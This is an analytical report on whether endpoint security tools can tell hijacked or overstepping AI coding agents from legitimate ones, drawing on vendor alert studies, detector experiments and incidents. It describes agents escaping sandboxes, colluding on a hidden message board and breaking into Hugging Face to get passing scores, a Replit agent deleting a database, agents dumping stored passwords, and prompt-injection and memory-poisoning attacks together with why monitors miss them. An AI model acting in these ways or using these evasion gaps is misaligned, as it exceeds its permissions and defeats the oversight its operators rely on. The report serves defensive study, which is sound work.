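The percentages probably come from small totals. The four credential rules have shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. The three largest shares of the blocking rules match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Larger totals could round to the same percentages, but all seven would be unlikely to fit totals this low by chance. If the blocking total was 73, one laptop more or less would change a share by more than a percentage point.

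Sophos calls the study a first pass and says the shift in its telemetry is not yet large. The Hacker News describes the study as a narrow window on one vendor's customers, which seems fair. The examples are good evidence that working agents set off these alarms, but the reported shares are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs.

CrowdStrike, another EDR vendor, comes closest to comparing agents with people. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) reports that agents trigger leads for its threat hunters at 2.5 times the rate of humans on the endpoints it monitors. But when CrowdStrike (2026) announced its yearly threat report, it wrote that the leads from agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of those from humans. These are different claims, since leads from agents could grow faster and still be fewer than those from humans. CrowdStrike gives no totals for either claim and doesn't say how many of the leads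 turned out to be attacks. It also sells a product for monitoring agents.

### What lay behind 73,000 alerts

Intezer's study is much larger and includes verdicts. Intezer reviewed 16.9 million alerts, found that about 73,000 were AI-related, and sorted those into three groups.

| Group | Share | Approximate number | What Intezer puts in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | Legitimate activity that tripped a detection |
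| Unsafe use | 5.8% | 4,200 | No compromise, but a genuine exposure |
| Real attacks | 0.02% | 15 | A confirmed compromise or attacker operation |

Intezer did not confirm any compromise by an organisation's own agent. The attacks it confirmed were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, such as an invoice fraud that cited a supposed contract with Anthropic. The "AI-related" alerts therefore include emails that no agent had touched. Intezer says that developers' tools dominate the data, but it doesn't say how many of the 73,000 alerts came from agents on endpoints.

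Sophos found much the same in the cases its managed detection service handled. Its *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that analysts had tagged as involving AI. Of these, 34 involved a real attacker, who nearly always distributed malware under the name of a known AI product. Another 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered behavioural rules, and 27 only mentioned AI in passing. The share of real attacks is far higher than in Intezer's data, probably because most false alerts never become cases. In two cases, a malicious software package had run on a customer's machine, and Sophos could not establish whether a person or an agent had installed it.

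Some of the alerts in Intezer's data were mistakes. Anthropic's signed installer for Claude desktop set off a ransomware rule at several customers because the rule matched things that ordinary installers do. Another rule reported a possible reverse shell, a connection that lets an outside intruder control a machine. Codex had actually started PowerShell, which looked for a free port on the laptop itself and launched a script from the developer's project.

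A customer of the security company Rapid7 describes an even simpler mistake in *FP*, a post on the company's forum. Claude Code regularly checks which versions of Python a machine has by searching with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any ending of a name. Rapid7's rule flagged the wildcard as an attempt to disguise a command and raised a high-priority alert each time.

High severity did not reliably indicate danger either. In Intezer's AI-related data, one rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict. The rule was meant to catch attackers moving tools between machines, but it fired while a developer's agent was setting up a shell environment. One busy laptop or one poorly matched rule can therefore skew the results of even a study this large.

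Intezer found that 77% to 99% of the alerts from the noisiest rules were benign. The exception, at only 37%, was a rule for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste and run a malicious command. Its share was lower because the rule fires on coding agents that users have launched in permission-bypass mode, which Intezer counts as an exposure in itself, and not because the rule caught more attackers.

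Yet Intezer also says launches in this mode are the largest single source of false positives. It evidently put the same kind of event sometimes in one group and sometimes in the other, and it doesn't explain how it decided. The split between its 94.1% and its 5.8% is therefore less exact than it looks.

### The coding tool that copied a process's memory

One incident in Intezer's study looks like an attack from start to finish. The coding tool Cursor started PowerShell, which ran temporary scripts and then used a Windows component to copy a process's memory. Intruders do this to steal passwords, which programs often hold in memory.

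Intezer concluded, hedging with "seems" and "likely", that the agent was trying to solve a debugging problem and chose a dangerous way to do it. This is plausible, because developers do copy a program's memory to find out why it crashed. But Intezer cites only the chain of processes, the scripts and the commands as evidence, with no prompt and nothing from the agent's session record. Its confidence that no agent was hijacked depends partly on similar judgements about thousands of alerts.

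### Hijackings that a study of alerts would miss

Intezer found no compromised agents among its 16.9 million alerts, but it could have missed a few. A hijacking that didn't trigger a customer's detection rules would not appear among the alerts. Even if a hijacking did raise an alert, Intezer could have mistaken the agent's actions for a developer's work and dismissed the alert as noise.

There is some reason for caution about Intezer's automated verdicts. Its product rated 79.8% of the AI-related alerts benign and the other 20% or so suspicious or malicious. Unsafe use and real attacks together made up less than 6% of the alerts, so at least seven in ten of the suspicious or malicious verdicts were for activity that Intezer's researchers later called noise. The product also automatically closed 81.7% of the alerts, more than it had rated benign, so at least 1,400 alerts were closed without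 an analyst seeing them despite a suspicious or malicious verdict. Most of these were presumably harmless, like nearly everything else in the data.

The product passed 5.4% of the AI-related alerts to a human analyst. Intezer advertises a rate below 2% for its customers' alerts overall. If the two rates are comparable, AI-related alerts reach an analyst nearly three times as often as other alerts. Intezer also counted 685% more AI-related alerts in June 2026 than in February.

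Intezer sells automated alert triage, so it benefits from finding many harmless alerts. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against compromised agents, stresses the danger of agents instead. Neither has published data that would let outsiders check its conclusion. Intezer's finding that most alerts about agents are harmless is still plausible, because most endpoint alerts were harmless before agents arrived.

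### One session, stage by stage

Elastic studied a single macOS laptop whose owner used Claude Code. Two investigations led its analysts to the laptop on 23 July 2026. One was into an internet domain with a bad reputation on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security scanners. The other was into a group of alerts, including one from a rule for AI tools that install persistence.

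The laptop had been setting off alerts for days before 23 July. On 20 July, Elastic's software flagged two programs for private network connections as malicious, though such programs have ordinary uses. On 21 July, it flagged a Python script that was requesting data from an analytics service. On 22 July, it raised a burst of alerts about programs that AI tools had started. Elastic divides the events of 23 July into four stages.

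1. **The session.** Claude Code ran with permission-bypass options.
2. **The login.** A shell under the agent kept requesting the login page at a temporary public web address until the page responded. It then sent a user name and password and fetched a summary of spending. A rule for connections to suspicious domains fired.
3. **The tunnel.** The session started a program that connects a service on the laptop to a public web address, which lets anyone with the address reach the service from outside without any change to the firewall. A rule for suspicious web services fired. The same day, Elastic's software flagged a second tunnelling program in the project's folder as malicious.
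4. **The persistence.** Shells under the agent installed LaunchAgents, which are files that tell macOS to start a program when the user logs in. Their names referred to a server, several tunnels and a watchdog. The watchdog ran every 60 seconds, and the session checked that the public login page still answered. The rule for persistence by AI tools fired.

The session also searched the list of running programs, which set off a minor rule for process discovery. No rule covered the whole sequence, so an analyst had to join the alerts by hand or with a query to see that they belonged together.

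### Why Elastic left two readings open

In the harmless explanation, which fits all four stages, the laptop's owner had built a dashboard to track advertising spending and wanted to reach it remotely. The agent therefore published the dashboard through a tunnel, tested the login, and made sure everything would restart after a reboot.

These actions also fit an attacker setting up lasting access to the machine. A password went to an anonymous, temporary address. The repeated requests to the login page resembled malware checking in with its controller, and the LaunchAgents would preserve access after the session ended. A status message in the script was in Russian, which can lead an analyst to suspect Russian-speaking attackers, although many developers write Russian.

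The usual ways of settling such a question did not help. Scanners flag the tunnel services because attackers abuse them, but developers also use them every day. Analysts checked the tunnel provider's main web page, but it had no information about who had been using the tunnel. The telemetry had not captured the options used to start the tunnelling program, so Elastic had to reconstruct a typical command. Above all, Elastic was working from process, file and network events, which don't record what the user asked for.

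The harmless reading seems more likely because it explains why the session fetched advertising figures and kept testing a login page. The other reading is still possible, since advertising accounts are worth stealing from. Elastic advises analysts to write down both readings in such cases. Elastic evidently chose this session because it was ambiguous, so although the case shows how little analysts can conclude from the telemetry, it doesn't indicate how common such sessions are.

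Other machines produced shorter, similarly puzzling cases. One Cursor agent tried to extract decrypted passwords from the keychain, where macOS stores them, apparently to get access tokens for a project-management service and its own tools. Elastic's software blocked the attempt. On another machine, Claude Code in permission-bypass mode downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection and tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files.

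*Codex Red*, from the security company Huntress, describes a similar case in which the company's analysts were able to tell Codex's activity from that of attackers. In March 2026 a developer installed Huntress' EDR software on a Linux machine after its fans had become very loud. The software raised alerts almost at once. Codex triggered some of them by checking whether the developer's web application was responding. At least two groups of attackers triggered others. They were using the machine to mine cryptocurrency and later stole passwords and keys from it.

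Codex's commands looked so much like the attackers' that the analysts had to read Codex's session logs and the developer's chat history and compare the timestamps with those of the alerts. Huntress calls this work necessary but time-consuming. A SOC that had blamed every alert on the developer's agent would have left the attackers in place.

### False alerts and correct alerts on unsafe work

Many of these alerts, such as Sophos' alert on the decrypted browser secrets, are benign triggers, which correctly match legitimate activity. SOC analysts described this kind of alert to Alahmadi and colleagues. Rapid7's alert on the search for Python was wrong, however, because the disguised command it reported did not exist.

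Security products have a category for correct alerts on harmless activity, but they don't apply it consistently. The cloud applications section of Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* defines a "benign true positive" as activity that is suspicious but not malicious, such as an authorised test of a company's defences. For endpoints, Microsoft tells analysts to classify an accurate but unimportant alert as a true positive and then suppress it. Its menu also offers "Informational, expected activity". Three careful analysts could therefore give the GStack alert three different labels, and the same rule would have a different error rate under each.

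The category also conflates whether someone authorised the work with whether the work was safe. In one of Intezer's cases, an agent that needed a stored access token wrote every secret in the macOS keychain to a temporary file. Intezer saw no attacker and no ill intent, but while the file existed, any program that could read it could have taken all of the user's passwords. A SOC would therefore be wrong to close an alert on this as developer activity.

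Sophos and Elastic both defend such alerts. Sophos lists the decrypted browser passwords, the writes to the start-up folder and the repeated download attempts, then comments, "The fact that an AI agent did them does not make them safe." Elastic wants alerts for credentials sent to tunnel addresses, new tunnels and new LaunchAgents to remain high-severity even when a trusted agent is responsible. Even on the harmless reading of Elastic's own case, the laptop's owner had put a private dashboard on the public internet behind a single password. CrowdStrike's threat hunters watched an agent try to complete a data-sharing task by putting sensitive company files in a public repository. If it had succeeded, the files would have been as exposed as if a thief had posted them.

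The strength of this defence depends on which alerts are counted. The precision of Intezer's AI-related alerts is 0.02% if only attacks count as correct and about 5.8% if unsafe use counts too, which still leaves 94% as noise. Sophos' figures look more favourable to the rules, since more than half of the blocking hits concerned credentials, where Sophos thinks an alert is often justified. But Sophos counted only hits from rules it trusts enough to block an action, while Intezer counted every alert. The two might also disagree about the same event. For example, GStack's use of browser passwords fits Intezer's definition of noise, because it is legitimate activity that triggers an old rule.

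An analyst who spends twenty minutes establishing that a developer's agent did something careless also has twenty fewer minutes to look for intruders. The fix is probably to change a setting or talk to the developer, and neither requires a SOC. Some companies may prefer to decide in advance what agents are allowed to access, so that fewer of these alerts need investigating.

Unsafe use can also make a real hijacking more damaging. According to Intezer, permission-bypass mode allowed a publicly documented supply-chain attack to succeed, because a developer had started a coding agent with its permission prompts switched off and malicious code could run freely. But in every sample of the mode that Intezer examined among its own customers, the agent was doing legitimate work.

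## Can behaviour alone separate a hijacked agent from a working one?

A detector that looks only at behaviour can't tell a hijacked agent from a working one when both leave the same record of actions. For example, a hijacked agent might read password files or install packages, but users ask working agents to do both every day. Behaviour can still expose a hijacking that ends in an unusual action, and tests published in 2026 suggest that many of the attacks researchers stage end that way.

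### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis developed the argument for a different problem, finding agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. They divide everything a sensor can observe about a program into behaviour and identity. Identity is any text that names a particular piece of software or service, such as a product's file name, its publisher's signature, or the host name or address range of a remote server. Everything else is behaviour, including the shape of the process tree and the number, length and timing of network connections. Generic names such as python.exe count as behaviour because they show what kind of process is running but not whose product it is.

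In their notation, the observable footprint of a program p is a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave identically but have different identities. Any detector that depends only on behaviour gives both twins the same result. If one twin is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on the other program.

A script might keep a connection open to a model provider and pass commands to a shell. If its owner points the same script at a package index instead, it becomes ordinary automation with the same process tree and connection pattern.

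The statement is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say. Its importance depends on how many real programs are nearly twins. Many are on a developer's machine, where build tools, test runners and administrators' scripts also keep encrypted connections open and start shells.

### Twelve agents and nine harmless workloads

Canale and Soulis tested the argument on one Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents. Most of these called a real model provider every five seconds and sent a harmless command to an open shell at each call. The calls used an invalid key, so no model ever answered. They also tested three AI components that aren't agents by themselves, such as a client that calls a model but has no tools.

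Three of the nine harmless workloads were twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted two package indexes and a Microsoft business service. Five others were ordinary developer tasks, such as downloading code or building a program, and the last was a script that had inherited a setting meant for model services.

The researchers compared two behavioural rules. The narrower one flags an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that holds a connection on the usual port for encrypted web traffic and has a shell among its descendants. The broader one flags any process that meets the same two conditions. Their own program, Agent Detector, first checks for signs that a process is using a language model, mainly a connection to a service in its catalogue, and only then examines what the process does. They ran the whole test five times and used the majority result.

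| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| File names of known AI products | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any process with connection and shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation with npm, the package manager for JavaScript. Both missed an agent whose model ran on the laptop and an agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

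The researchers built the twins to defeat these rules, so four false alarms in nine are weak evidence of how often the rules would be wrong in an office. The package installation and the false alarms on the laptop's own software are better evidence, because nobody designed them as twins. Among the laptop's software, the broader rule flagged the code editor VS Code, Windows Explorer and a real copy of Claude Code.

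### Misses and corrected rules

Agent Detector's perfect score has several caveats, most of which Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 agents but missed one with intermittent connections in every run.

It also missed all three agents in a separate set of harder cases. One reached its model through a relay that the catalogue didn't list, one ran for only five seconds, and one ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop. The behavioural rules did catch the agent behind the relay, so behaviour can help where identity evidence is missing.

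The test's timing also made detection easier. The detector identifies many providers from Windows' record of recent name lookups, and the entries that the researchers measured expired within five minutes. It normally scans once an hour, but in the test it scanned within seconds of each agent's start. When the researchers instead scanned for the intermittent agent at 40 random moments, they found it 15 times.

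The researchers also corrected the detector after seeing its test results. An early version flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next version missed all four agents whose providers share network addresses with unrelated websites. The researchers fixed both faults and reran the same test, so those five cases show only that the corrections work. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for Agent Detector's precision, 74% to 100%, overlaps with the narrower behavioural rule's interval of 39% to 91%.

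More importantly, the experiment tested whether an agent was present, not whether anyone had hijacked it. No agent in the test received a hostile instruction. Agent Detector would report a hijacked copy of Claude Code the same way as a working one, because both are Claude Code.

### Why identity helps less against hijacking

This paragraph is an inference from Canale and Soulis's argument, which they don't apply to hijacking. A hijacked agent is usually still the same signed program, running under the same user account and connected to the same model service, so the identity evidence that distinguished agents from their twins doesn't change. If the agent's behaviour also matches that of a working one, a detector that uses both behaviour (β) and identity (ι) still can't tell the two sessions apart.

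Identity evidence keeps some value, because a hijacked agent may contact a server that the user's agents have never contacted before. But if it contacts only familiar services, what remains is whether the user or the company allowed the action as part of the task. An investigator therefore needs evidence of three things:

- **Action:** what happened, such as a process reading a file.
- **Identity:** which program and account did it, and which service they contacted.
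- **Authorisation:** whether the task justified it.

Endpoint telemetry contains plenty of evidence about actions, a fair amount about identity and very little about authorisation. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) calls the resulting problem on shared supercomputers the "hijacked authorized agent". In Li's example, a user asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one project, and hostile text in a log leads the agent to read another project's files. The user belongs to both projects, so the operating system records only permitted activity.

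Li then lists what existing controls check. A login establishes who the user is, file permissions determine what the account may open, and an action log records what the agent chose to do. None of them shows whether the action came from the user's request or from the hostile log. Li's position paper reports no measurements, but the example is enough to show that permission for an account is broader than permission for a task. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to tools. An agent shouldn't be able to call a tool, even an authenticated one, unless the user's request justifies the tool's effect.

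Behaviour can fail to separate hijacked sessions from working ones even when the two differ. Because hijackings are rare, most sessions that show a pattern can still be working ones, even if the pattern is far more common in hijacked sessions.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same argument directly about compromised agents. Many agents keep files of memories, instructions and settings that shape their later work, and they update some of these files themselves. An outsider who hijacks such an agent can make it write something harmful to those files. The harmful write can come from the same account, go to the same file and use the same operation as a legitimate update, so a detector that receives only those details can't distinguish the two.

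The researchers compared 55 attacks with 60 ordinary runs on Linux, using a simplified version of the agent OpenClaw. In 32 of the ordinary runs, the agent legitimately changed its own files.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Matches with behavioural rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
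| UNICORN | Unusual provenance graphs | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model | Unusual size or timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |

AIDE flagged exactly the 32 ordinary runs in which the agent had updated its files, so it detected updates rather than attacks. STIDE, which analyses system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file), flagged almost everything. The statistical model raised fewer false alarms but could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks, because the others didn't produce the kind of write it measures. The two models with the fewest false alarms (three in 60 runs) caught at most 15 of those 23.

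Chen and colleagues also checked whether the chain of causes behind a write reveals an attack. They paired 21 attacks with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42 runs, the provenance graph identified the changed file and traced the change to the agent. In 13 of the pairs, the content that prompted the write had come from a file, so the graph could in principle connect reading that file with the later write. It did so in 12 of the 13 attacks and all 13 clean runs. The graph traced changes well but did not distinguish attacks from clean runs. Scoring the order of alerts, as RapSheet does, would reveal little difference between the two runs in such a pair.

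These results come from a hard case, because the researchers chose files that the agent is supposed to change. They also ran 20 of the 55 attacks directly under the agent's account instead of persuading a model to carry them out. They don't claim that every attack resembles a legitimate update, and they note that isolation works well against an agent that tries to contact a forbidden server or alter a protected program.

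### The same two actions, wanted and unwanted

Two everyday actions show how much of the difference between a hijacked agent and a working one appears in telemetry. An agent may read a credential to deploy software or to send the credential to an outsider, and it may install a package that the user did or didn't ask for. This comparison is an inference from what endpoint sensors record.

| | Reading a credential | Installing a package |
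|---|---|---|
| Destination | Often different | Usually the same package registry |
| Data touched | The same credential; a deployment also reads the finished software | Different package files, unpacked in the same way |
| Timing | A connection soon after the read in both cases | No dependable difference |
| Visible only in the request | Whether the user wanted a deployment, and to which account | Whether the task called for the package |

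Suppose a developer asks an agent to publish a website. The agent reads an access token, starts the hosting company's tool and uploads the site. A hijacked agent reads the same token and sends it to an outsider's server. The hijacked agent may send less data, because a token is much smaller than a website. But a normal deployment usually sends the token too, because the tool uses it to log in. Encryption hides the contents from the network, so the connection alone doesn't show whether the token was used to log in or was stolen.

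The destination is therefore the best clue, but harmless work can also involve unfamiliar addresses. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a model that looks for prompt injection in the sequence of an agent's steps. Of the model's 14 false alarms in one test, six came from web tasks, where opening an outside site looked like an attack because the address wasn't among the user's known ones. The model gave 12 of the 14 a probability of attack above 99%, so a stricter threshold would hardly have helped. The laptop in Elastic's case sent a password to a temporary public address, but its owner may have been testing a dashboard.

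A theft can also use a familiar service. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a data-theft detector on 4,360 harmless sessions. In each session, an agent recalled something from memory and then drafted or sent an email to the user's team. The detector flagged any session in which the agent recalled something before sending a message. Theft and ordinary work involved the same operations, and only the recipient's address differed. An endpoint sensor that records connections but not messages would record a connection to the same mail service in both cases.

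The destination hardly helps to distinguish a malicious package installation from a legitimate one, because the package manager contacts the same registry, unpacks files and may run an installation script in both cases. The package's name appears on the command line, but that is evidence of identity rather than behaviour, and it is conclusive only if somebody already knows the package is malicious. Timing hardly helps either, because agents often install something halfway through a task after a build fails.

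The user's request may not show whether an agent has been hijacked either. Someone who asks an agent to fix failing tests rarely lists the libraries it may add, so installing a package the user didn't mention isn't necessarily unauthorised. *AIRGuard* (2026) includes installing a dependency and reading a file among the steps that can look useful in isolation, and argues that such steps should be judged by whether the task and the company's policy justify their effects.

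Finding out which text prompted an action isn't enough either, because an action the user authorised can still depend on outside text. In an example from *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The user authorised the payment even though it depends on information from outside the request. Installing packages can work the same way. If a user asks an agent to set up a project, the project's own instructions normally list what to install, and following them is part of the task. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if outside text leads to a real effect that the user didn't authorise.

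An overstepping agent could install the same package with no hostile text anywhere, and only its session record might show why.

### Hijackings with unusual outcomes

Attackers who hijack an agent often need it to do something that hardly any user would want, such as sending a password outside the company or making the attacker's program start at every boot. If working agents almost never do such things, a detector can flag a hijacked agent without knowing what the user asked for. This is the best argument for behavioural detection, and it has some experimental support.

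*AgentSpy* (2026) reports a test on five tasks from a benchmark that hides attacks in skill files, which are add-on instructions for coding agents. The researchers ran each task five times with the attack and five without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained one. Fixed rules applied to the agent's system calls caught 14 of those 18 and raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

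All four misses came from one attack, in which a script added a hostile destination to the project's settings for sharing code. The agent never sent anything there, so the harmful outcome hadn't yet happened. The absence of false alarms in 32 clean runs is encouraging, but it is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 9%, and the runs repeated the same few tasks.

Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules and left richer behavioural features to future work. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already tried such features on a related problem in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, nearly all the system calls coming from Claude Code and its tools inside sealed containers. They then compared harmless sessions with those in which an attack took effect.

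Typical malicious and harmless sessions were almost indistinguishable, with the median session in each group starting seven programs and contacting 11 outside addresses. The groups differed at the extremes, where the top 1% of malicious sessions each started more than 23,000 programs, compared with 63 or more for the top 1% of harmless ones. Attacks meant to exhaust the machine's resources probably account for much of that gap.

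Rules that King and colleagues adapted from Falco's default set flagged every session, harmless or malicious, because Claude Code routinely starts shells, opens system files that look sensitive and creates hidden temporary files. Detectors trained on the sessions did much better. For kinds of attack they hadn't seen in training, detectors using system calls alone gave a randomly chosen malicious session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one between 73% and 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

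The best of these detectors was a small language model that read a summary of each session, including network addresses and the paths of temporary files. When the researchers hid most of those addresses and paths in both training and testing, its score fell from 92% to 76%. The lower score comes close to measuring behaviour without identity, and it suggests that behaviour alone helped the model detect hijacking, but much less than behaviour and identity together. The gap could differ outside the laboratory, because the researchers chose the addresses and files used in their attacks, and a model might learn to recognise them.

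A model with a high score can also still raise many false alarms. In a separate comparison limited to tampered tools, where the training data included all kinds of attack, the same type of model caught 82% of attacks with a false-positive rate just under 1%. If one session in 10,000 is hijacked, as assumed earlier, fewer than 1% of that model's alerts would be correct.

More than half of the malicious sessions in the full collection involved tampered tools. In many of these, the tool's own code did the damage while the agent continued its work, so detecting them is closer to detecting ordinary malware than to recognising a hijacked agent. The recordings were also more detailed than those some companies would have. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that Carbon Black's telemetry leaves out individual reads and writes.

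Canale and Soulis suggest richer features, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives and the link between the end of an answer and the next command. These two could distinguish an agent from a build script, but they would probably help less with detecting hijacking, because a hijacked agent still gets its answers from the same model and acts on them in the same loop.

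## What did defenders see when agents were hijacked or overstepped?

Four public incidents show how defenders found out that an agent was doing something it shouldn't. Members of the Nx community reported tampered packages, security researchers reported the tampered Amazon Q extension, and a Replit customer discovered that the software company's agent had deleted his database. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, the site's automated triage of security telemetry flagged the intrusion. About a week later, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. None of the published accounts names an endpoint product as the source of the alert.

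### Malware that called on the developer's own agent

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the maintainers' account of the attack. The attackers used a flaw in the project's automated workflows to steal the token that authorised new releases. When somebody installed a malicious package, it ran a script that searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository.

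The security company Snyk adds Amazon's Q to the list of agents and reports that the malware prompted them to inventory sensitive files. Snyk believes this was one of the first documented cases of malware using AI assistants in this way. The malware was already running with the developer's rights, so it could have searched the disk itself. Instead, it had the files read by a program that the developer had installed and trusted.

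Endpoint telemetry could have shown most of this. A sensor would have recorded npm starting a script, the script starting a coding agent, and GitHub's command-line tool sending data to GitHub. The agent's place in the process tree is the best clue, because developers usually start agents from a terminal or an editor, and a package has little reason to start one during installation. A rule that detects install scripts starting agents would probably raise fairly few false alarms, though nobody seems to have published a false-positive rate for it. The upload is a much weaker clue, since developers and their agents routinely send files to GitHub.

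The malware may also have added a shutdown command to users' terminal start-up scripts, which Strumpflohner tells them to check. That change is easier to judge because hardly any user would ask an agent to make it, so a rule on changes to these scripts could catch it whether the agent or the malware was responsible.

People raised the alarm first. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the first malicious versions to 6:32 PM and the first public warning, an issue somebody opened on GitHub, to 8:30 PM. The attackers published another malicious version 12 minutes later, according to a copy of the maintainers' advisory at OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities. Npm had removed most of the packages by 10:44 PM, so Strumpflohner says they were live for four hours, but the advisory lists two that stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, nearly 12 hours after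 publication.

Strumpflohner thanks community members for alerting the maintainers, but he also says the maintainers detected the attack because the packages lacked signed provenance records, which tie a package to the system that built it. Both can be true if the warning came first and the missing records confirmed it. The records were missing from the moment of publication, but npm let people install the packages without them. Checking the packages' identity before installation could have stopped this attack before any agent ran.

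On 28 August, after the packages had been removed, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Datadog Security Labs reports that the first phase leaked more than 2,000 secrets and the second exposed thousands of repositories. Strumpflohner doesn't say whether any endpoint product caught or missed the malware. He says only that the script "attempted" to use the AI tools, not how often an agent complied.

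### The Amazon Q instruction that failed to reach the agent

An attacker had already tried something similar in July 2025 with Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to VS Code. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes how the attacker inserted commands meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token with overly broad rights let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

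Customers received the malicious code, but AWS says a syntax error kept it from executing and that it changed nothing in customers' environments. According to the more precise vulnerability entry that Tenable reproduces, the inserted code did run when the extension started, but the error prevented it from successfully calling the Q agent. The agent therefore never received the instruction, and the hijacking attempt failed.

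An endpoint sensor would have detected almost nothing suspicious. The editor loaded an official update from the expected publisher, and at most the extension then tried and failed to start another program, both of which are routine for software.

If the call had worked, the local and cloud damage would have looked very different from the endpoint. A rule that counts deletions could have fired on the loss of local files, though perhaps only after many were gone. The cloud resources were on Amazon's servers, so the laptop would have shown only a genuine tool contacting Amazon with the user's own credentials, just as it would for an ordinary change to those resources. Amazon's logs would have recorded the deletions.

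In the first version of its notice, copied in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS credited security researchers with reporting the change. AWS called the change an attempt and said it had affected no end users. By 25 July, AWS had revised the notice to say that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. The revised notice still didn't include the date the code was inserted or released, so readers can't tell from it how long the code went unnoticed. AWS also told customers to stop using version 1.84.0 because the inactive code was still on their machines.

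### OpenAI's agents and the intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest incident involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out by exploiting Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. They then used credentials found on the public internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of its production machines or containers and download four private code repositories.

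OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Part of the cause was that some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When the agents could not exploit the program they had been assigned, they looked for another way to get a passing score.

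### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice. Its report describes four signals between May and July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Incident-response leaders did not know the significance of the board as late as early July |
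| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open services | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable | Responders found that agents had administrator access, then shut down and rebuilt the service |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual identity-related calls linked to Artifactory | Responders stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

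The alert of 27 June was correct, and responders worked out that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. They still decided that the evaluation could go on. A port sweep by a coding agent in an office would be hard to explain, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so the staff on duty had to decide whether this attack was part of the test. They evidently thought it was, or at least that it was tolerable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the decision as a missed warning, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

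By 5 July the agents had held administrator access for nine days. An outage revealed the compromise, so responders might have learned of it even later if the agents had used the service less. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the flaw it had found, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI's report does not describe any alert triggered by the attack on Hugging Face itself. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the intrusion at Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face three days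 earlier, but as a worried customer. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the discovery of the credentials from a conference talk by OpenAI.

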